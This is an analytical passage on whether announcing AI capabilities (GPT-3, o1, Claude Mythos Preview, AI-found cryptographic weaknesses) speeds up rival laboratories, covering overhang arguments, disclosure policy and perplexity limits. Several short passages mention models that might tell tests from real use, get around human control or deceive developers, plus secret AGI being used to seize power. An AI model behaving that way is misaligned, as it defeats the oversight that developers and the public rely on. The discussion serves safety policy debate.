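One figure in Cottier's data supports the case for shared causes more strongly than his discussion does. Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, a little over a third of what GPT-3 took. Google was therefore willing to use a comparable amount of compute on a single language model four months before the GPT-3 paper. It had not yet shown the same interest in a general-purpose model with far more parameters, but it was closer to building one than its reputation for hesitancy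 suggests.

The pattern of releases is harder to interpret. SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023), compiled by an American think tank on technology and national security, lists three models before GPT-3, none in the rest of 2020, and 25 in 2021. This pattern would fit GPT-3 persuading many organisations to start projects that took most of a year to finish, but it would also fit cheaper compute and better software bringing the whole field to the same point at about the same time. The list is also incomplete, since it omits Turing-NLG, which Microsoft announced in February 2020.

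The strongest version of the shared-cause explanation is multiple discovery, in which another laboratory reaches the same result independently. Cottier thought a developer that had already built something like GPT-2 could have read the scaling-law paper in January 2020, prepared for two months, trained for one and published in May. Some OpenAI staff had worried that somebody would beat them to it. But as far as he knew, nobody publicised a GPT-3-like model until the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA a year after GPT-3. Such a project takes less than a year, so the later projects probably began after GPT-3 appeared. He concluded that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have made the discovery in about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

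The lack of announcements from rivals in 2020 doesn't rule out that one of them had a model like GPT-3. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher for a year, so another company could have trained a similar model in the first half of 2020 and kept it private. Cottier put the chance below 50% that a rival had been about to publish the same result and held it back because OpenAI published first. He reused his six-month estimate for DeepMind and Google as his estimate for multiple discovery, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

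### Six months compared with what?

The size of the effect also depends on what we compare it with. If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, rivals would have had neither the example nor the pressure of a competitor that was ahead. If OpenAI had built the model and kept it secret, rivals might still have learned part of the news from rumours and departing staff. If it had published the paper but never opened the API, most executives would not have known what GPT-3 could do, though specialists would. An estimate of the harm done by the demonstration should compare what happened with a world in which OpenAI still built GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper still came out, but the public never saw GPT-3.

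Cottier's two estimates of six months use different comparisons. For DeepMind and Google, he asked how much it mattered to know that GPT-3 existed, though he could not say whether they learned this from insiders, the GPT-3 paper or the publicity. For multiple discovery, he also supposed that the scaling-law paper had not been published. That paper revealed much of the method, so the second estimate includes more than the effect of knowing that GPT-3 existed.

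How unusual GPT-3 was also depends on which models it is compared with. In 2020 it was the only publicly known model of its type above Cottier's threshold of 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which uses the same threshold without Cottier's restrictions on design, counts 11 models above it in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Someone who asks when a company would next have used that much computation on any single model will therefore expect a much shorter wait than someone who asks when a company would have used it on a model of GPT-3's type.

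### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be dated plans from inside DeepMind and Google. If DeepMind had reserved the chips for a model of Gopher's size before the GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020, the paper can't have prompted the decision, although earlier rumours might have. If the planned size jumped in June, the paper is the more likely cause. A jump in late July or August, after developers had posted many examples of GPT-3 writing code on Twitter, would suggest the publicity was the cause. Kevin Scott's 2019 email to Microsoft's leaders became public only because of a court case, and similar documents from 2020 may exist.

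Without such records, researchers could compare spending on different kinds of AI within one company. Cheaper chips should have helped Google's translation, image and game-playing projects as well as its language models. If only spending on general-purpose language models rose sharply in the second half of 2020, GPT-3 becomes a more plausible explanation. The scaling-law paper could also explain such a rise, since it too concerned language models, but it came out four months earlier, so its effects should have begun sooner. Public lists of finished models are too imprecise for this test, because training times and publication decisions make the dates uncertain by up to a year.

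Sutskever said in 2025 that everyone "suddenly" realised they should scale, and Brin acknowledged the same year that Google had underinvested, but neither said when Google would have scaled up if OpenAI had not publicised GPT-3. No estimate from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced Cottier's.

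## Do rivals catch up quickly when the method is withheld?

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of this question than GPT-3, because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described much of how it had built the model. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It showed what o1 could do but withheld most of the details of its training. Within 19 weeks, four other developers had released models that reasoned in a similar way.

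### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, contained test scores and a short explanation. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad, and beat experts with PhDs on a set of science questions. OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to improve o1's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think, and OpenAI published plots of both trends.

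It did not publish the model's size, the training problems, or how it scored the answers. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users. Rivals who read it could have trained their own models to imitate it.

o1 is not a pure case either, since every rival could see from the plots where extra compute would improve results. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, treats the plot for thinking time as a new scaling law, which developers could use to estimate how much better a model would reason with more compute for each answer. It also concludes that o1 uses no explicit search, in which a program generates and compares many lines of reasoning, and that OpenAI instead chose the simplest option, training the model to explore and backtrack within a single chain of thought.

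### The followers

| Date | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 19 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 19 |

When the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) launched its preview, it claimed to match o1-preview on two mathematics tests and published its own curve showing scores rising as the model reasoned for longer. The speed surprised people who followed the field. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a LessWrong post published the same day, was written by someone who had until then thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

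However, the preview looked weaker than o1-preview outside mathematics and coding, so the catch-up may have been narrower than the table suggests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that, on the tasks it examined, no model with freely downloadable weights had matched o1 even 11 months later.

The test of whether rivals could catch up without knowing the method also ended in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 with a paper that, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, gave a close look at how it had trained the model. R1's licence let anyone train new models on its outputs. Later developers could copy DeepSeek instead of guessing at OpenAI's method. Moonshot could not have copied R1 for Kimi k1.5, because the two models came out on the same day.

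### What else could explain ten weeks?

Ten weeks is very little time to choose, complete and launch a project. But DeepSeek had a head start, because it could add reasoning to a base model without training a very large one from scratch. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the base model for the preview was smaller than DeepSeek's existing 236-billion-parameter model. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had also published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1.

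Much of the rest was public too. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of a trick that people had been exploring since a May 2022 paper showed that models reason better when told to think step by step. Several laboratories were probably working towards something similar. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a page promoting a podcast interview with o1's creators, the investment firm Sequoia Capital calls the combination of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind DeepMind's AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many laboratories. Rivals had also heard rumours. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which turned out to be o1.

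OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, part of its speed came from access to a product, which rivals would not have if a company only announced a result. But o1's outputs did not include its raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the part that was new.

DeepSeek had therefore probably begun before September. It learned something from o1, since its R1 paper credits OpenAI's models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. But we can't tell from the ten-week gap how much time that saved. If a project was already half finished, o1 may have saved a few weeks by settling which version to pursue. If DeepSeek dropped other work in September to start from nothing, o1 could have saved it a year, though that is less plausible given the algorithm it had published in February. The announcement may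 also have affected the launch more than the research. DeepSeek put a preview online while the downloadable model and the API were still "coming soon", possibly because it wanted to show quickly that it had kept up.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), it had found previously unknown flaws in every major web browser and operating system. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave only around 40 organisations access, and that it expected another company to release a similarly capable model in six to 18 months.

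OpenAI needed less than a month. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. No model before Mythos had managed it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a later comparison, using a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
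|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Six tasks that take experts over eight hours | Solved all six every time | Solved five every time |

When AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task on every attempt. Only Mythos completed AISI's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, so GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos but still behind it.

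Anthropic's announcement of Mythos can hardly have caused this. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo from March 2026, before the announcement, in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining, the first main stage of training, on a model codenamed Spud. OpenAI was already shutting down its video app to free computing capacity for Spud, which became GPT-5.5, and other projects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that senior AI and government officials expected models with strong hacking skills from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

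Anthropic also had no special hacking method to hide. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that the company had mostly been making its model smarter and better at coding in general, which made it better at hacking too. Every leading laboratory was trying to improve its models' coding. Altman said OpenAI was seeing "similar results" with its own coding model, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Mythos "not a special model" within a week of the announcement.

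OpenAI caught up in weeks, but it would have done so at nearly the same time if Anthropic had said nothing. At most, the announcement could have affected the last stages of training, the tests OpenAI chose to run, or the launch date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point* repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. That figure was wrong, and anyone who trusted it would have mistakenly concluded that the announcement saved OpenAI five months.

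### A rival that named its reason

The Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology looks more like a rival that reacted. In June 2026 it unveiled two AI tools, one for finding software flaws and one for defence. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that 360 presented them as a domestic answer to a capability that China could not do without. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, explained the motive in a speech quoted by Quartz (2026), saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others".

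This is close to what Beria wrote to Stalin about the hydrogen bomb, except that 360 had not waited for the Mythos announcement to start its work. On 24 April, only weeks after that announcement, Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) described the company's AI work. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told the publication that 360 seemed to be presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos. He thought some of the company's claims might be exaggerated but still took them as a sign that the underlying abilities were maturing.

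The comparison was also good advertising. Zhou called the flaw-finding tool the "Chinese Mythos" and said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. He admitted it was still 20 to 30 per cent less capable than American models. Mythos clearly gave 360 a name for its product and an argument for its importance. It may also have brought the company more money or a faster schedule, but Zhou's speech is weak evidence of that, because he would have had reason to say the same about a project already on time.

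### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Later in 2026 two companies revealed even less about a result. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

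Rivals already knew that AI was useful for this kind of work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. By 28 November, outsiders were speculating that AI companies had further results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, but the companies confirmed a week later that they had such results.

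The word "separately" is the most informative part of the statement about whether secrecy will hold. If two companies each found such weaknesses without the other's help, a third with a similar model could probably do so too. But the companies did not say they had found the same weaknesses. Without the dates, outsiders also can't tell whether one company began looking after hearing that the other had succeeded.

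Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that no country or small group of companies can count on keeping a mathematical result to itself. She supports careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use, but not slower research. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. If she is right, the statement mainly affects when other people find the weaknesses. They learn from it that there is something to find, and its recommendation to move faster to the new standards points them towards the older systems that those standards replace.

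### How far behind are followers now?

The most regular measurements of catch-up compare closed models, which a developer keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a broad index of ability. The research group Epoch AI has averaged the gap since January 2026 on its own index. Its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap in hacking ability, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, repeated the 6-7 month figure on 23 October.

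| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend on how the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Earlier, *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would mean the followers are further behind than they look.

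Forecasts of the lag have varied just as much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes it as a rival to leading American models on important benchmarks. The October figure for hacking falls within Amodei's range, and although K3's release made his estimate look too long, those benchmarks did not necessarily measure hacking.

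As with GPT-3, a short lag does not prove that announcements sped anyone up. A follower that improves as fast as the leader, but has fewer chips, may match every result three months later whether or not the leader announces anything. And if announcements sped up both companies equally, the lag would not change.

Ordinary progress is fast enough to produce such short lags. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a rival whose models can handle tasks half as long as the leader's will reach the leader's present level in less than five months. It may keep up that pace through better chips, published research or staff who have changed jobs. Once the leader releases its model, the rival can also study it and perhaps train on its outputs, and so learn much more than it could from the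 announcement.

Followers lag further behind in hacking than in general capabilities, even though hacking received enormous attention after Mythos. This hints that publicity is not the main reason followers catch up, but only weakly, because the two indexes use different tests and open-weight developers may have had less interest in hacking. Restricted access may also have slowed followers down more than the publicity sped them up.

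### Choosing a direction

By the time of o1, every large laboratory already knew that more compute makes better models, but an announcement could still help them decide which of several approaches to use it on.

Suppose a laboratory has four ideas for making its models reason better, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. If it doesn't know which to try first, it will test two and a half of them on average, which takes five months. A competitor's announcement that reveals the right one cuts this to two months, saving three. If the laboratory's researchers already thought the right idea 70 per cent likely, and the others 10 per cent each, they would have tested it first anyway. Their search would have taken 3.2 months on average, so the announcement saves only 1.2. For a laboratory rich enough to test all four ideas at once, the announcement saves no time in the search,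 but it lets the laboratory use the other three teams' compute on the idea that works.

The ideas in this example had real counterparts in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes two approaches that the company tried and abandoned: a separate model that scored each step of the reasoning, and a tree search like those used in game-playing programs. OpenAI's description of o1 suggested a simpler method. If DeepSeek had already dropped both approaches when o1 was announced in September 2024, the announcement confirmed its decision but saved it little work. If DeepSeek tried them afterwards, the announcement wasn't specific enough to steer it away from them.

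OpenAI learned less from Mythos about what to pursue than DeepSeek learned from o1, because OpenAI was already making its models better at coding, and hacking skill came with that. The cryptography statement could save a rival more time, because a company that already has a strong enough model only has to set it to work once it learns that such a model can find weaknesses in a particular kind of cryptography. A company that learns of a new kind of model still needs months to build one, even if it knows the right approach.

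## Could showing capabilities early reduce the risk?

If a demonstration brings a rival's next model forward by six months, dangerous AI does not necessarily arrive six months sooner. Progress may slow afterwards because the rival has already spent money or used techniques it would otherwise have had in reserve. Some researchers argue that this slowdown recovers part of the lost time, and that the recovered part may be the more valuable. Another argument for showing capabilities early is that people outside the AI companies need to know what the technology can do, and that this knowledge may reduce the risk by more than the lost months add to it.

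### Using up the overhang

Veedrac, the commenter who doubted that OpenAI had sped up AI by more than a few years, also thought the company's demonstrations might make AI safer. In August 2020 he compared existing methods to an undetonated stock of uranium that researchers were refining a microgram at a time. He thought the worst outcome would be for researchers to solve every hard problem without building large versions of their systems, because the final step to superhuman AI would then be trivial and take only money. If companies scale up as they go, each improvement needs more research and thought, so other people can see it coming. Veedrac accepted that scaling up this way might bring AGI slightly closer.

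Suppose the largest model costs $5 million to train and every company keeps its budget at that level for six years. Then one company decides the technology is worth a $500 million training run. Its next model uses a hundred times as much compute as any other, and nobody has studied models of intermediate size. If companies had instead raised their budgets tenfold every three years, they would have reached $500 million on the same date, but researchers would have had three years to study a $50 million model first. By Jones's estimates from 2020, the largest technology companies could easily have afforded a jump from $5 million to $500 million.

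In the discussion of *Are short timelines actually bad?*, one contributor accepted the argument but warned that it supports faster progress only where the speed comes from greater spending. A demonstration can lead companies to spend more, which uses up part of the reserve. It can also lead them to find cheaper ways to train models, which enlarges the reserve because the same unspent budget can then pay for a bigger jump.

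### What half a year is worth

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced then would bring overall timelines forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on better chips, newly trained researchers and finished products. These take time, so impressive results can speed them up, but by less than a year.

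Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and a demonstration prompts so much extra work that next year's models appear today. By Christiano's figure, dangerous AI then arrives in nine and a half years. People get nine and a half years with the better models before then, instead of nine, but lose the year they would have spent with today's models.

Christiano pointed out that the gain and the loss cancel out if later time is twice as valuable as time now. In general, the trade breaks even when the share of time repaid, multiplied by the relative value of later time, equals 1.

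| Share of the lost time repaid | How much more valuable later time must be to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 4 times |
| 0 | No value is high enough |

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) guessed that half the time lost to faster progress would be regained later if the progress was in language model agents, programs that have a model work through a task in many steps. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from none of it to 90%. He expected later time to be more valuable because researchers would by then be able to reproduce failures in the laboratory and study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought an extra day while AI is very powerful was probably worth two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. He also considered one extra day for policy work in 2023 far better than two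 a few years earlier, because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do.

The time gained from a later slowdown is more valuable only if the slowdown comes late enough. In Christiano's example, AI companies buy every available chip. They could train bigger models the following year, but further increases would have to wait for the manufacturer to make more chips, and then for new factories. The slowdown would therefore begin within a year or two. If dangerous AI is ten years away, people would spend much of the extra time with models only slightly better than today's, when a day is little more useful than it is now. Trading time now for time later looks better if dangerous AI is close, though companies might then reach it before they run short of chips.

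Christiano also acknowledged in a footnote that repayment averages zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day must bring the endpoint forward by exactly a day. Repayment is positive in neglected areas, where companies would otherwise do the easy work later. He put it well below zero for improvements in chips, so a day gained there brings the endpoint forward by more than a day. By this reckoning, a demonstration does less harm if it persuades companies to write better software for agents than if it persuades them to pay for chip factories.

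By 2023 Christiano thought faster progress was probably harmful, though less so than people feared. He thought it had probably switched from helping the world to harming it at around the time of GPT-3. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thought, companies would have used up the easy improvements sooner, later scaling would have been slower, and people would have had longer to respond. So his argument mostly reduced the estimated damage. If slower scaling later recovered half of the six months Cottier estimated, for example, the net loss from GPT-3 would be three months. Cottier's estimate covers only DeepMind and Google.

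### When the time does not come back

Christiano gave his half-year figure in reply to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which criticised an earlier version of his argument. Conjecture saw no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities, since a developer does both by getting more out of existing models. It thought each discovery could have large effects later, so progress would not necessarily slow down afterwards.

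Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to think step by step. According to Conjecture, for a few years hardly anyone knew of this technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once it became widely known, laboratories began training models to reason this way, and the models became much more capable. Conjecture believed the delay before then had drastically slowed progress. It added in the discussion that the technique also made models more impressive to outsiders, which attracted attention and investment.

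Christiano disputed the history. He said several people had found the trick independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. The trick failed to spread because it did not yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3. If he is right, keeping quiet about the trick gained almost no time.

Conjecture illustrated its general point with a graph of exponential growth, in which a small early gain brought catastrophe much closer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose views Conjecture had also criticised, replied that exponential growth does not have this effect. If capabilities double every year, a sudden gain of 10 per cent brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days. The shift is the same whether the gain comes today or in nine years, although the later gain is larger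 in absolute terms.

Shah's objection is right about the graph, but Conjecture's argument still holds if a demonstration raises the rate of growth. If excitement over a result attracts enough money to cut the doubling time from 12 months to 11, ten doublings take 110 months instead of 120. That saves ten months, far more than the original 50 days. Christiano's claim that an early speedup is later offset depends on the opposite effect, in which growth slows because the easy improvements have already been made.

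There is little evidence about which effect is larger. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies progress, told Christiano that the group's preliminary work had found no sign that a large advance changed the rate of progress afterwards. If so, the amount of time lost to an advance would stay the same. But the researcher warned that the dataset was small, probably incomplete, and had not been rigorously analysed.

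Events since 2023 fit both interpretations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. So the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT did not lead to slower progress, at least not soon. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, so Conjecture was right about how much models could gain from training on chains of thought. In 2023 Christiano had asked what the significant gain was supposed to be. However, people had known of the technique for years before companies fully exploited it, and progress then jumped, as the overhang argument predicts. If companies had exploited it earlier, the jump might have been smaller.

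### Christiano's case for telling people

Christiano's other argument does not depend on recovering any of the lost time. He made it at the request of ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a team that tests whether AI models could cause a catastrophe. He wanted the team to publish its tests, the results, and its observations about models' strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing to publish small improvements in agent design that the team could not easily separate from the results. He accepted that this might increase investment in AI.

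Christiano thought developers would take too few precautions if they underestimated their own systems. When a laboratory decides how much to spend on guarding a model against theft, for example, it mostly considers how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer may fail by assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use or get around human control. He also thought that governments were unlikely to act without evidence of dangerous capabilities or a serious accident, and that clear information would make reckless policies harder to defend. He believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

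He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20 per cent, acceleration would raise it by only 2 to 4 per cent. He thought the harm was small partly because enthusiasts were already pushing so hard that they were running short of compute and trained staff, so each additional person won over would speed progress less. Recent progress had also come mainly from scale and more efficient training, which did not require detailed knowledge of what models could do. He also noticed that people blamed so many different things for acceleration that their claims, added together, explained well over 100 per cent of the variation in the pace of progress.

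Christiano's most important reason was that published results mainly inform outsiders. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, and he thought those pushing hardest for progress had the least to learn. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it would have been in 2020, when the outsiders GPT-3 might have persuaded included executives and finance directors who controlled budgets. Once ChatGPT had convinced them, those who still had something to learn were mostly officials, academics and the public.

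A company's demo also differs from the reports he was defending, because a company launching a product chooses examples that work. ARC Evals described what models failed to do as well as what they could do, and such a report can reduce enthusiasm.

### Did a safety test inspire AutoGPT?

One commenter suggested that ARC Evals had already sped up AI by accident. In March 2023 OpenAI published a document that covered the risks of GPT-4, its new language model, and described how ARC Evals had tested it as an agent. Later that month a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal by setting itself one task after another. The commenter thought AutoGPT's creators had got the idea from OpenAI's document.

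If so, a safety test had created an idea hazard. But the commenter offered no evidence for the link and doubted that the test had made more than a few weeks' difference, because others were building similar tools, such as LangChain. Christiano likewise thought several people had developed such tools independently. He added that the tools became popular before they worked in practice, so an earlier start may not have led to useful agents any sooner.

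He was also less worried about speeding up agents than about speeding up other kinds of AI. An agent like AutoGPT works in steps that a person can read and judge. If such agents work well, people can also reach a given level of ability with smaller models, which he considered less likely to deceive their developers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, still favoured sharing information about capabilities, but not for this reason. He expected companies to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would make their planning much harder to inspect. His forecast was partly right. Companies did turn to reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, but o1 and its successors still write out much of their reasoning in words.

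Another reader worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. The public would then learn what AI could do but not which company was ahead. The team replied that its first report had a similar effect because it gave only the number of agents that completed each task. Reporting results this way would have hidden little about GPT-3, when only one company had such a model, but it could hide the ranking that encourages companies to race when several have comparable models.

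### Kinds of openness

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. He was more worried that sharing source code and science would tighten the AI race, and he suggested only that openness about capabilities might do the same.

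His overall verdict depended partly on whose interests count. People alive today may gain from faster progress, because some of them will die before they see the benefits of AI if it comes late. Someone who cares mostly about future generations has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a disaster. Christiano's five-to-one ratio doesn't account for whose interests count, because he compared only effects on risk.

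Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he wrote that he had come to believe they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that secrecy worried him more. He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between creating a leading capability and announcing it, and he expected the gap to grow. A few dozen people might then have to decide whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy, and whoever controlled it might use it to seize power.

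Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their best internal test results and their arguments that their systems were safe. He also proposed giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He estimated that ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would then go into checking the models and the safety arguments.

Kokotajlo argued that showing AI capabilities early would tell foreign rivals little, since Stalin had known more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The Soviet case only partly supports him, because Soviet leaders did little with the stolen secrets until Hiroshima convinced them that the bomb mattered. His argument therefore depends on rivals already taking the technology seriously, which is far more plausible of AI companies in 2025 than of Soviet leaders in 1942.

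A reader objected that his proposals could still help other American companies, which do not spy on one another as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. Published results would point them towards promising research and help them raise money, and access to the models might let them train on the outputs. Someone else answered that investors and people in the industry mostly knew what was happening anyway, but that the wider public was harder to persuade because it could dismiss rumours as hype without a credible source. A public result persuades sceptics who would ignore a rumour, including both legislators considering a safety law and directors considering a bigger budget.

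### Limits that rivals can see

Disclosure can also help companies that want to slow down together. In Grace's game, each player does best by copying the other, so a player who could see the rival holding back would have a reason to do the same. If both keep their progress secret, each has to guess whether the other is holding back.

By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

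Perplexity is another way to express the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. If the loss is L, the perplexity is e^L. Their formula gives GPT-2 a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For GPT-3, the formula predicts a loss of 1.60, or a perplexity of about 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on perplexity sets the lowest value a model may have.

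Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. Within weeks, Jared Kaplan, who had led the scaling-law paper and was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures. OpenAI's disclosure thus led one close rival to make a similar disclosure, but outsiders would not yet know if it had also prompted a rival to train a bigger model.

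Kaplan doubted that perplexity was enough, because it describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, and so misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. At a fixed perplexity, reasoning models that anyone can download improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which he considered far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

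A useful agreement would probably have to cover other measures too, and the more it covers, the more companies have to reveal. A perplexity curve shows rivals how far a company has progressed but reveals little about how it did so. If companies also had to report how much compute they devoted to reinforcement learning and what they gained from it, rivals would learn where to put their own compute. Publishing their positions could also be dangerous if the agreement then failed, because each company would know exactly how close its rivals were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that was the most dangerous condition for two closely matched enemies.

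### Telling regulators or telling everyone

Much of the benefit does not require a public announcement. A developer can use private tests to learn what its model can do and then choose precautions. A regulator needs the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, but competitors do not have to see them. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, they gave the government much more information than they gave the public.

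California law already lets officials learn about some dangers of an unreleased model before competitors do. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests. But a regulator would need much more than these summaries to enforce a limit on capability.

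Outside inspectors could provide more information than published curves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also said it planned to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That access would solve the problem that a company can publish an honest curve but omit its newest model.

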